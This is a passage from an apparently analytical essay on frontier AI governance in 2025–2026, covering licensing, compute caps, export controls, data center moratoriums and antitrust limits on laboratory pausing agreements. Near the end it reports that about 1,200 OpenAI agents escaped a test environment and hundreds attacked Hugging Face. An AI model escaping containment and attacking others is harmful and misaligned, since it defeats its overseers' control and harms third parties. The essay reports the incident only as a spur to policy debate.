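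A regulator has to be able to tell whether a training run needs a license before the run starts, so in practice the trigger is training compute. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explains why compute is a poor guide to danger. California's SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, around the time OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold but was better at coding and mathematics than many frontier models. Counting the operations is also difficult. For instance, if one model generates training data for another, the law has to specify whether the compute used to generate that data counts.

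Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply rules to companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. Regulators could then examine everything a company does, including how it uses models that it never sells. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't argue for a license, but their spending threshold would suit one. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework (AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, 2023) combined the approaches by proposing to license developers according to the kind of model they made.

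### The same cost for a small and a large developer

Suppose a license costs a developer $50 million a year in staff, security and outside tests. That would be 0.1 percent of revenue for a large developer with $50 billion a year, but 25 percent for a startup that expects $200 million in its first year.

The wait would also hurt the startup more. The large developer can keep selling its existing models during the review, but the startup has nothing else to sell. It has $300 million in the bank and spends $50 million a month. After paying for the license and waiting three months, it has $100 million left. If the regulator refuses the license and the startup has to fix the model and reapply, it runs out of money before the second review ends. Some investors would foresee this and decide not to fund the startup.

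A shortage of qualified inspectors could have the same effect. In the newsletter commentary *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, Amuse on X imagines a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months. Few new bridges would get built there, even though nobody has banned them.

An economist would count reduced competition as a drawback of licensing, but someone worried about race dynamics could see it as a benefit, since fewer teams usually means less risk. The remaining companies would also have more power over prices and over how the technology develops.

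### The capture objection

Regulatory capture is the usual objection to licensing. Soon after Altman's testimony, Americans for Prosperity's *Congress should not create Sam Altman’s regulatory moat for AI* argued that he could easily support a license because OpenAI already had billions of dollars behind it, and that a small startup with a better product might stay small to avoid the cost of complying. The group also feared that officials would use licenses to punish companies whose chatbots they disliked.

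The best-known theory of how such rules come about is "bootleggers and Baptists", devised by the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted the ban because it removed their legal competition for a day. According to the theory, a regulation lasts longest when it has both kinds of supporter. In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle applied the theory to Altman, who asked for an agency that could grant licenses and "take that license away".

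The argument works even if everyone involved is sincere, and Yandle allows that Altman may have been. Safety advocates make a moral case that politicians find hard to oppose. The laboratories provide the technical knowledge that a new agency lacks, so the standards come to resemble what the laboratories already do. Smaller rivals then have to copy those practices, at a much greater cost relative to their size. Companies that hold a license have a reason to defend the licensing system even if it does little for safety.

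*Frontier AI Regulation*, the main licensing proposal, has 24 authors, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies its rules would cover. The paper warns that regulators who know less than the industry are easier to capture, and that regulation can strengthen incumbents even when the regulators are experts. It suggests precautions such as waiting periods before former regulators may work for the companies they supervised.

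Yandle's evidence comes from other industries, including the printing rights that Elizabeth I granted in sixteenth-century England. These cases show that capture happens, but not how likely it is in AI or whether it would outweigh a reduction in the risk of catastrophe. The objection is also weaker when a market is already closed to nearly everyone, since a $50 million license will not deter a company that can spend $10 billion on chips.

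### Whether exemptions solve the problem

The simplest reply to the capture objection is to exempt small developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, applies its strictest duties only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, according to Amuse on X. If licenses used the same revenue threshold, the $50 million cost in the earlier example would be at most 1 percent of a licensed company's revenue. Governments could also subsidize smaller applicants, as Anderljung and colleagues suggested.

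However, exemptions can undo the safety benefit. In the earlier example with public capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the risk of disaster was 70 percent. If a license makes both companies keep their safety at 0.6 or higher, the follower can no longer win by dropping its precautions. The leader can then raise its safety to 0.9 without being overtaken, and the risk falls to 10 percent. But if the law exempts only the follower, the 0.6 minimum still limits the leader's score to 0.2. The follower can then overtake it with a safety level just under 0.3, and the risk returns to about 70 percent.

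An exempt company with a capability of only 0.1 would be too far behind to catch a leader that obeys the rules. The exemption should therefore cover only companies in that position. Revenue is a poor way to identify them, because a new company can have a strong model before it has many customers.

Defenders of licensing also point to how the laboratories responded when lawmakers drafted specific rules, since a company that expected regulation to protect it from competitors would presumably have been more supportive. OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans and reasonable care but no license. In May 2025, Altman told senators that "we just need to keep doing the things that have worked for so long", which Fortune (2025) noted was far from his position two years earlier.

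This is some evidence against the capture theory, though a company can support licensing in the abstract and still fight a specific bill that would bind it. It may also support weak federal rules to replace stronger state ones. In October 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would let the federal government block dangerous models but would also override some state laws, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

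The best evidence of whether licensing protects the public or incumbents would come from how the agency treated applicants. Licensing would seem to protect incumbents if the agency approved nearly everything the large laboratories submitted while newcomers with similar test results waited longer. Refusing a leading laboratory's model for published technical reasons would suggest that the license was a safeguard, provided outside retests confirmed the fault. Counting new companies wouldn't be enough to tell, because the price of chips already keeps most of them out. The FRONTIER Act would produce some of this information by requiring yearly studies of the market for outside assessors, covering its capacity, independence and barriers to entry.

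*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorize several private bodies, rather than a central licensing agency, to certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Newcomers could enter the market without a certificate, but so could the most reckless developer if it was willing to risk being sued.

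### Laws that require disclosure

Most governments have chosen to require disclosure rather than licenses. The European Union's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risks. Their developers must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce those risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission can order a model off the market, but developers don't need its approval to release one. California's SB 53 makes large frontier developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, creates similar duties. Under these state laws, a developer that discloses a serious danger may still release the model.

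China has something closer to a licensing system. Since 2023, many public generative AI services there have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch, although the review focuses largely on political content.

President Trump explicitly ruled out a federal license. His executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Nothing in that part of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to the text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). An earlier version set the review period at 90 days, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That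 Use AI*, which also noted that the delay before public release could be longer than 30 days.

### Export controls as a license

The United States already restricts entry into frontier AI development by nationality. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a government license to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. The rule mainly affects Chinese laboratories that want the chips for training. They can't qualify by showing that their models are safe, which American laboratories don't have to show at all. The controls therefore protect America's lead in AI more directly than they reduce the risk from dangerous models.

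US export controls on chips have not kept Chinese developers far behind. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, helped supply restricted chips to China. By November, members of Congress were seeking stricter controls in the annual defense bill.

Ten days after Trump's order, the government used export controls to make Anthropic stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the government seemed to be worried about a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards, but that other public models could find the same software flaws without any bypass. Anthropic argued that applying this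 standard to everyone would essentially stop all new frontier releases.

The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on June 30. It wrote in its letter that a license was "no longer required" to export the models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Meanwhile, OpenAI had agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Twelve days later, the administration reportedly cleared a wider release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to a license, because after Anthropic's experience no laboratory could safely treat a government request as optional.

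That seems right for those two companies in the summer of 2026, though two cases don't establish that every later release needed approval. The episode also doesn't fit the usual account of regulatory capture, because the government acted against a leading laboratory. It suggests a different danger, that the government could favor some companies over others. The administration finalized its framework in August without publishing it, so outsiders can't tell whether it treats companies equally. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor his family had invested in. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

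### New calls in autumn 2026

By September, several members of Congress wanted the government to be able to stop unsafe AI models. The FRONTIER Act would license independent organizations to assess AI laboratories, but would not require the laboratories themselves to have a license. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Senate negotiators were working on a similar power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Representative Josh Gottheimer wanted mandatory government review of the most advanced models because he thought private audits were not enough.

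A power to block releases is weaker than a licensing requirement because developers can release a system unless officials stop them. Officials have to notice the danger and act before the release, whereas a licensing agency that is slow or unsure can withhold permission.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes much closer to licensing. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on September 23, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House a day later. The House bill would pause the training of models that use at least 10^25 operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. A government review process would then apply, according to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill. A company that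 evaded the pause or the ban on superintelligence could face the "corporate death penalty", and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

An October essay in Common Dreams proposed that frontier developers be required to get a license before selling shares to the public. Companies that were already public would need one for their frontier work. A licensed developer would have to accept independent testing, carry insurance, and let regulators pause its work regardless of any computing contract. The last condition targets long-term computing commitments like Anthropic's. Anthropic sold its shares in November without such a license.

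The letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, but not for a license. Its signatories included the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. As of early December, Congress had not yet acted, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, and the main federal arrangement was a voluntary accord between Trump and the companies.

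## Caps on training compute

A compute cap makes any training run above a set number of operations illegal, however careful the developer is. A licensing agency, by contrast, can approve a very large run if the developer meets its standards.

Most laws that mention training compute use it for measures milder than a cap. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes thresholds that determine which models must meet requirements such as reporting and evaluation. A developer that crosses such a threshold takes on extra duties but may continue training.

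### Why chips are the target

Compute caps are a substitute for banning dangerous abilities directly, which would be ideal. A dangerous model might be impossible to contain once it existed, so a ban, like a license, needs a measure that can be used before training starts. Compute works because developers can estimate it in advance. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* adds that compute roughly tracks both capability and cost, and that outsiders can check it by monitoring chips.

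Chips are easier to track than software because so few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the market for the specialized memory the chips need. China is developing its own supply chain, which could make these companies less of a bottleneck.

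Compute is as imperfect a measure for a cap as for a license. Some models become more capable by using more computation when they answer a question, and a cap on training doesn't cover that computation.

### Miotti's treaty

Andrea Miotti, one of the designers of MAGIC, proposed an early worldwide cap in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). The treaty would ban AI systems trained with more than 10^24 operations and regulate those above 10^21. Governments would review the limits at least once a year, because Miotti expected better algorithms to make smaller training runs dangerous. The ban would apply to both civilian and military systems and cover possession and use as well as training, so companies would have had to withdraw any existing model above the limit.

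The treaty leaves most of the enforcement for later. Countries would report their own "large concentrations" of chips, a term the treaty doesn't define, and negotiate over an inspection agency. The treaty would take effect 60 days after a second country ratified it, even if neither country had a frontier laboratory. It defines operations as 32-bit calculations, although laboratories now do most of their training with 16-bit or smaller numbers. Read literally, that would exempt much of the training the treaty is meant to stop.

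*Taking control*, Miotti's companion paper, suggested that the United States or Britain could start with a national cap. In its scenario, most major AI powers would sign a treaty within a year of Britain's AI summit in November 2023, but they did not.

### The MIRI draft

MIRI's technical governance team published a much more detailed plan two years later. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed a coalition led by the United States and China, each with a veto. The rules would depend on the size of the training run:

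| Operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval in advance, then monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Above 10^23, in further training of a model older than the agreement | Banned |

For a run in the monitored range, the developer would have to submit its training code and data and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing.

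The limits are low. A run of 10^24 operations cost about $1 million in 2025, and DeepSeek used about four times as many for its R1 model. Scher and colleagues wanted a wide margin because nobody knows how much compute it would take to build a superintelligence, and because they expected algorithms to improve before any agreement took effect.

Governments would have 120 days to find every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Large data centers could stay in place under private ownership, but inspectors would monitor them with cameras and measurements of power use. Inspectors could also repeat some of the declared work to check that the owner had described it honestly. Another method is to connect the chips with slow cables, which allow inference (running a finished model) but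 make training impractical. Owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors couldn't verify.

People could keep using existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10^24 limit and had released many for anyone to download, so no government could recall those. The limit on further training is meant to prevent large improvements to existing models.

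### What 16 chips can do

The size of the largest unmonitored cluster determines how long a secret training run would take. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If chips average half their maximum speed because they spend some of their time waiting for data, sixteen H100s perform about 7.9 × 10^15 operations a second. H100s are twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which some developers now use for training.

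| Number format | Time to reach 10^22 | Time to reach 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 15 days | 4 years |
| 8-bit | 7 days | 2 years |

The 8-bit figures are the better test of the agreement, because the agreement would count every 8-bit operation in full. Scher and colleagues also use them, and call running at half speed realistic but optimistic. An owner of 16 chips could therefore cross the monitoring threshold within about a week, but would take much longer to reach the banned level.

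Several owners working together would need much less time. If 25 hidden sites each had 16 chips and lost no time to communication between sites, they could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month. The chips would cost about $12.5 million. The agreement would forbid linking the sites, but inspectors would have to find them to enforce this, and Scher and colleagues admit that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

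### How quickly better algorithms could undo a cap

Suppose the cap took effect when the largest training run used 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly the largest known in 2025. The largest legal run would then be 500 times smaller. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer can match an older model with a third of the compute after one year and a ninth after two. At that rate, a legal run could match the model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations after log 500 ÷ log 3 years, or about 5.7 years.

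| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until a legal run matches the old frontier |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 5.7 years |
| 6 times | 3.5 years |
| 60 times | 1.5 years |

All the inputs are uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, so the frontier may already have reached 2.5 × 10^27. If so, the gap would be 2,500-fold and would take 7.1, 4.4 or 1.9 years to close.

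The threefold rate comes from a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold efficiency gain each year. The 95 percent confidence interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, and at those rates the 500-fold gap would take 3.4 to 10.7 years to close.

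The sixfold rate is near the fast end of that interval, while the sixtyfold rate is far outside it and best treated as a stress test. MIRI wrote that recent data seemed to show a much faster trend than threefold, but gave no figure. Comparisons between individual models can produce implausible estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that its own direct method, used carelessly, could show a yearly gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times.

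The gains from better algorithms also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient over ten years, but finds that the gain could be only 20-fold for training runs of 10^16 operations. A cap might therefore slow progress by preventing developers from training at the scales where new methods help most. However, a cap of 10^24 operations would still allow runs 100 million times larger than 10^16, so the gains could still be large.

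### Why the draft limits research

Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training because better algorithms would otherwise allow developers to train more capable models every year within a fixed limit on compute. If algorithms improved threefold a year, governments would have to lower the limit on unmonitored chips from 16 to about five after one year and to less than one after three to keep the same level of protection. Inspectors might eventually have to monitor consumers' computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

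Progress can also come suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, by itself reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about sevenfold. A similar discovery could make a training run under the cap dangerous before governments had time to respond.

The agreement would restrict research on how to train general-purpose models more efficiently, train them across scattered sites, or make better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. To enforce the restrictions, governments would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in some organizations. They could also pay researchers to do other work, as an international center founded in 1994 did for former Soviet weapons scientists.

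Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to frontier development. Governments could plausibly track that many people. A few researchers trying a different approach to AI on ordinary computers would be much harder to notice.

### What happens to competition

A cap would end the contest to train models on ever more chips. Almost any well-funded startup could afford the largest legal training run, so developers with billions of dollars would lose their advantage in scale. Companies would probably compete on algorithms, data and inference instead. The naval treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for numerical limits, likewise restricted battleships, and navies then competed in building cruisers.

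The MIRI draft's research rules would prevent much of this new competition. Companies could still compete on price, service and specialized products.

A cap that applied only to new training would give existing laboratories a large advantage. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could go on selling models trained with far more compute than the law allowed, and no newcomer could legally train an equal from scratch. Newcomers could start with a free model, but could use only 10^23 operations to improve it. Under a licensing system, a newcomer with enough money and good safety practices could at least apply to compete with the leaders. Miotti's ban on possession and use would treat old and new companies alike, but it would take away models that people already rely on. Governments could let companies keep the old models and regulate their prices, though neither plan includes this.

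If a cap on training compute holds, no laboratory can win the race by building a superintelligence, so the pressure to hurry should fall. If developers find a way around the cap, it may have brought them closer together. In the earlier example, where two developers had publicly known capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the risk of disaster was 70 percent. If a cap halved the leader's margin to 0.15, the leader's safety level would fall to 0.15 and the risk would rise to 85 percent. A cap that developers eventually evaded could still be worthwhile if researchers used the extra years to make safety precautions easier to adopt.

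### Whether anyone should be exempt

*Taking control* proposes letting only MAGIC, an international laboratory, exceed the cap. But if nobody knows how to build a system above the cap safely, MAGIC doesn't either. The exemption would also give every government a reason to seek control of MAGIC or demand its own exemption.

The MIRI draft exempts no laboratory. Officials could approve larger runs for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving cars and safety evaluations, but the United States or China could veto them. An earlier version, *Article IV*, required a two-thirds vote of the governing council. Exempting a purpose seems safer than exempting an institution, but only if inspectors can tell the purposes apart. That could be difficult, because a large model trained to answer doctors' questions might also be good at programming.

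Some safety researchers would rather keep building more capable models, slowly and under close control, so that those models can help with safety research. Scher and colleagues reply that early models may not be able to solve the hardest problems, and that more capable ones may be too dangerous to trust. No experiment has settled this dispute. Governments could start with the same cap whichever view they hold, then disagree about when to raise it.

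### Hidden projects and open defection

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centers with as few as 10,000 H100s from clues such as power use, but are less sure about sites with 1,000.

The agreement would allow up to 20 special inspections of suspicious sites a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But each inspection would need the approval of every member of the governing council, which would at first consist of only the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, though a refusal would look suspicious. To find out what was at the site, the other would have to rely on its spies and satellites, and on whistleblowers, whom member countries would offer asylum.

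If a country openly broke the agreement, a data center with 100,000 H100s, running at half their peak speed with 8-bit numbers, could pass 10^24 operations in less than three hours and reach 5 × 10^26 in about two months. Miotti's treaty would require a country to give six months' notice before leaving, but a country that ignored this requirement could finish such a run within those six months.

Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would slow a defector much more, perhaps by a decade or longer. Scher and colleagues decided against this because people would lose the AI services they already use. Their plan depends on other countries noticing a violation quickly and being willing to stop it.

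A cap in one country would be weaker still. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A national cap could give time to negotiate an agreement, but it would not replace one.

### The price of a halt

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up useful AI capabilities and America's technological lead, and would hurt industry and financial markets. The agreement could severely damage AI labs. Anthropic, for example, could serve customers with the computing power it has promised to buy, but it couldn't train the much better models that its investors are presumably counting on.

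The coalition would also need intrusive powers. It would track chips and researchers, and its director could tighten the limits for 30 days without the council's prior approval. Members could sanction countries that never joined and, if that failed, escalate to other ways of disrupting their projects. This could lead to the kind of conflict that Katzke and Futerman feared from a national race.

Critics might expect such powers to encourage authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues answer that the current path is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. As safeguards, they suggest shared international control, narrow legal authority and transparency. Their comparison is convincing only if superintelligence is a realistic prospect, since the surveillance would happen either way.

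The halt could last for decades. Possible conditions for ending it include a record of solving alignment problems over several years, broad agreement that the methods work, and a single development project under global monitoring. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might greatly reduce the risk but might not be enough. The ban would make it harder to collect some of the evidence for ending it, since researchers could not freely train larger models to test whether their safety methods still worked. The exemption for safety evaluations might help, depending on how broadly officials applied it.

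### Data center moratoriums

In 2026 the most active campaign to limit the scale of AI was against new data centers. Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act in March. The bill would stop the construction and expansion of data centers that use more than 20 megawatts or do large-scale model development, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The ban would last until Congress passed laws to require government review of AI products before release, protect workers, electricity customers and the environment, and make AI companies share their wealth with the public.

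The House version had nine Democratic co-sponsors in June but little chance of passing. Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer, who thought the bill would give China the lead, and Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, who called the moratorium "idiocy". Reason also argues that towns can already refuse data centers, so a national ban would take the choice away from towns that want them.

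Many states and towns considered their own limits on data centers, mostly because of electricity prices and local environmental damage. KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026) counted moratorium bills in at least 11 states by March, none of which had become law. Several cities and counties, including St. Charles, Missouri, had already imposed temporary bans. Bernard's *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (2026) found that about 11 percent of recent state and federal data center bills created or increased incentives for building, down from 32 percent in his previous count.

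In April, Broadband Breakfast's *Maine Set to Become First State to Halt New AI Data Centers* (2026) reported that Maine's House had passed a bill to pause data center projects of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027. In June, New York's legislature approved a 12-month freeze on permits, which would have been the first statewide moratorium in the country, according to Dalban's *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium* (2026). By early December, New York had a moratorium, but Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough* (2026) reported that lawmakers thought it was too weak and that a bill with strict new rules was on its way to the governor.

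A moratorium on data center construction is a poor substitute for a compute cap. Existing data centers can keep training larger models, and their owners gain an advantage over companies that haven't built yet. Even a new site just under Maine's proposed limit could hold nearly 10,000 H100s, at roughly 2 kilowatts each, and reach 10^24 operations in a little over a day. Developers can also build in another state or country. A national moratorium would slow the growth of American computing power more effectively, but it would not control how anyone used chips already installed. Turner Lee and West stress the need to hold companies accountable in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*.

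No government appears to have adopted a cap like Miotti's or MIRI's by December 2026. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to one, and proposed starting with smaller steps to build confidence. The nearest American equivalent is the House version of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, whose temporary pause would begin at ten times the MIRI limit. Congress has not passed it, and President Trump has treated data centers as essential to the country's growth and power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders, AOC Introduce Bill to Pause Data Center Growth* (2026).

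## Agreements among laboratories to slow down

Laboratories could also agree among themselves to slow down, without waiting for a government to impose a cap. Only a few companies would have to sign. But each could gain by secretly breaking the agreement, and a promise between competitors to delay their products may be illegal.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI made an early promise of this kind in its 2018 charter, committing to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

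OpenAI does not appear to have ever used the clause. The charter contains no test of which projects share OpenAI's values or how close they are to AGI, so OpenAI would be judging its own rival. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) responds to the worry that OpenAI might change its criteria by pointing out that it has none. The clause also seems to assume a single leader. If three companies were equally close to AGI, OpenAI could help one of them and all three would still be racing each other.

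### What laboratories would promise each other

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a more complete plan. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and deploying it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models. None would publish related research. They would resume only after investigating the problem and meeting agreed safety thresholds.

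If all laboratories pause when one reports a problem, the one that reported it doesn't fall behind. But this also gives every laboratory a reason to prefer easy tests, since one failed test stops them all.

The race model shows why a laboratory might cheat. In the earlier case of two teams that knew nothing about their capabilities, with e and μ both 1, each team chose a safety level of 0.5 and had an expected payoff of 0.25. If both promise complete safety and keep their word, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. But a team that trusts its rival does best by secretly cutting its own safety level to about 0.82, which gives it a two-thirds chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.54. The honest team's expected payoff falls to 0.33, and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 12 percent.

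If a team that catches its rival cheating also abandons the agreement, and both go back to expecting 0.25, cheating is worthwhile only when the chance of getting caught is below about 15 percent. By this estimate, inspectors could deter cheating even if they missed most violations, as long as they caught the rest before the race ended. Real laboratories may be harder to deter, because they have to pay for their chips even when they aren't training anything.

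### Why a delay can be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Normally, a company that is slow to improve its product loses customers to a faster one. If all the companies agree to be slow, customers get worse products and have no faster company to switch to. A court may see an agreement to hold back better models as similar to an agreement among oil producers to pump less oil.

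Courts usually treat agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output as illegal "per se", which means the companies can't defend themselves by explaining their reasons. They judge most other agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

A pause might be illegal even under the rule of reason, because avoiding a catastrophe isn't a benefit to competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because low bids would lead to unsafe work. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited this case as a reason to doubt that agencies may trade competition for safety.

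Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their plan, which differ greatly in legal risk. The assessments below are Felstead's.

| Version | What the laboratories commit to | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, though the public may press them to stop | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with each other to stop when a model fails | Considerable, and possibly illegal per se |
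| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, who tells them all when to stop | Still a risk, but independent and objective tests would help the defense |
| Legal requirement | Obeying a law that orders the pause | None |

OpenAI's charter promise falls between the first two. A company can stop competing on its own, but it can assist a rival only if the rival consents, and the two then have an agreement.

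Other forms of safety cooperation carry less antitrust risk. Laboratories can test each other's models, share reports of accidents or jointly build models for safety research. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most such work under the rule of reason. The risk increases if the companies also reveal prices or release dates, which a rival might be able to guess from seeing an unreleased model. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

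### Proposed exemptions

Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. Ventures that notify the government also pay damages of at most the actual loss, instead of the usual three times that amount. The act doesn't protect agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a product. Felstead would add an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review.

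The Law Reform Institute has drafted a separate antitrust exemption for exchanging information or assistance to reduce the risks of frontier models. It is modeled on a 2015 law that lets companies share warnings about cyberattacks. The government could still go to court to stop anticompetitive conduct.

The government could also act without Congress. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and they could write new ones. A company can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether the department would challenge a planned agreement. Most experts in the Chamber of Commerce's survey opposed an exemption but wanted such guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Guidance would give the laboratories only partial protection,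 because customers could still sue.

### The employees' letter and Amodei's essay

In July 2026 about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. A week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, 1,134 employees of the leading laboratories, including Amodei, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026).

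The employees' letter warned that automated AI research might accelerate progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. It said each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", so it asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier".

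The open letter from AI lab employees did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Fortune (2026) called its wording careful and slightly vague, and Nate Soares of MIRI thought it played down the danger. Support varied by company. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi reproduced a count in which about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google DeepMind. Musk's company was notably absent. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

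Amodei went further on September 12 in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He thought that slowing down might give researchers an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and that this could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
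2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The first step would provide the inspectors that the second one needs. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging, and will require government support". His plan would relax competition between American companies, but he also wanted to keep advanced chips from China so that it couldn't overtake the United States during a slowdown.

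### How rivals and governments replied

Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A promise to withhold capabilities would be much weaker, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly running an unreleased model.

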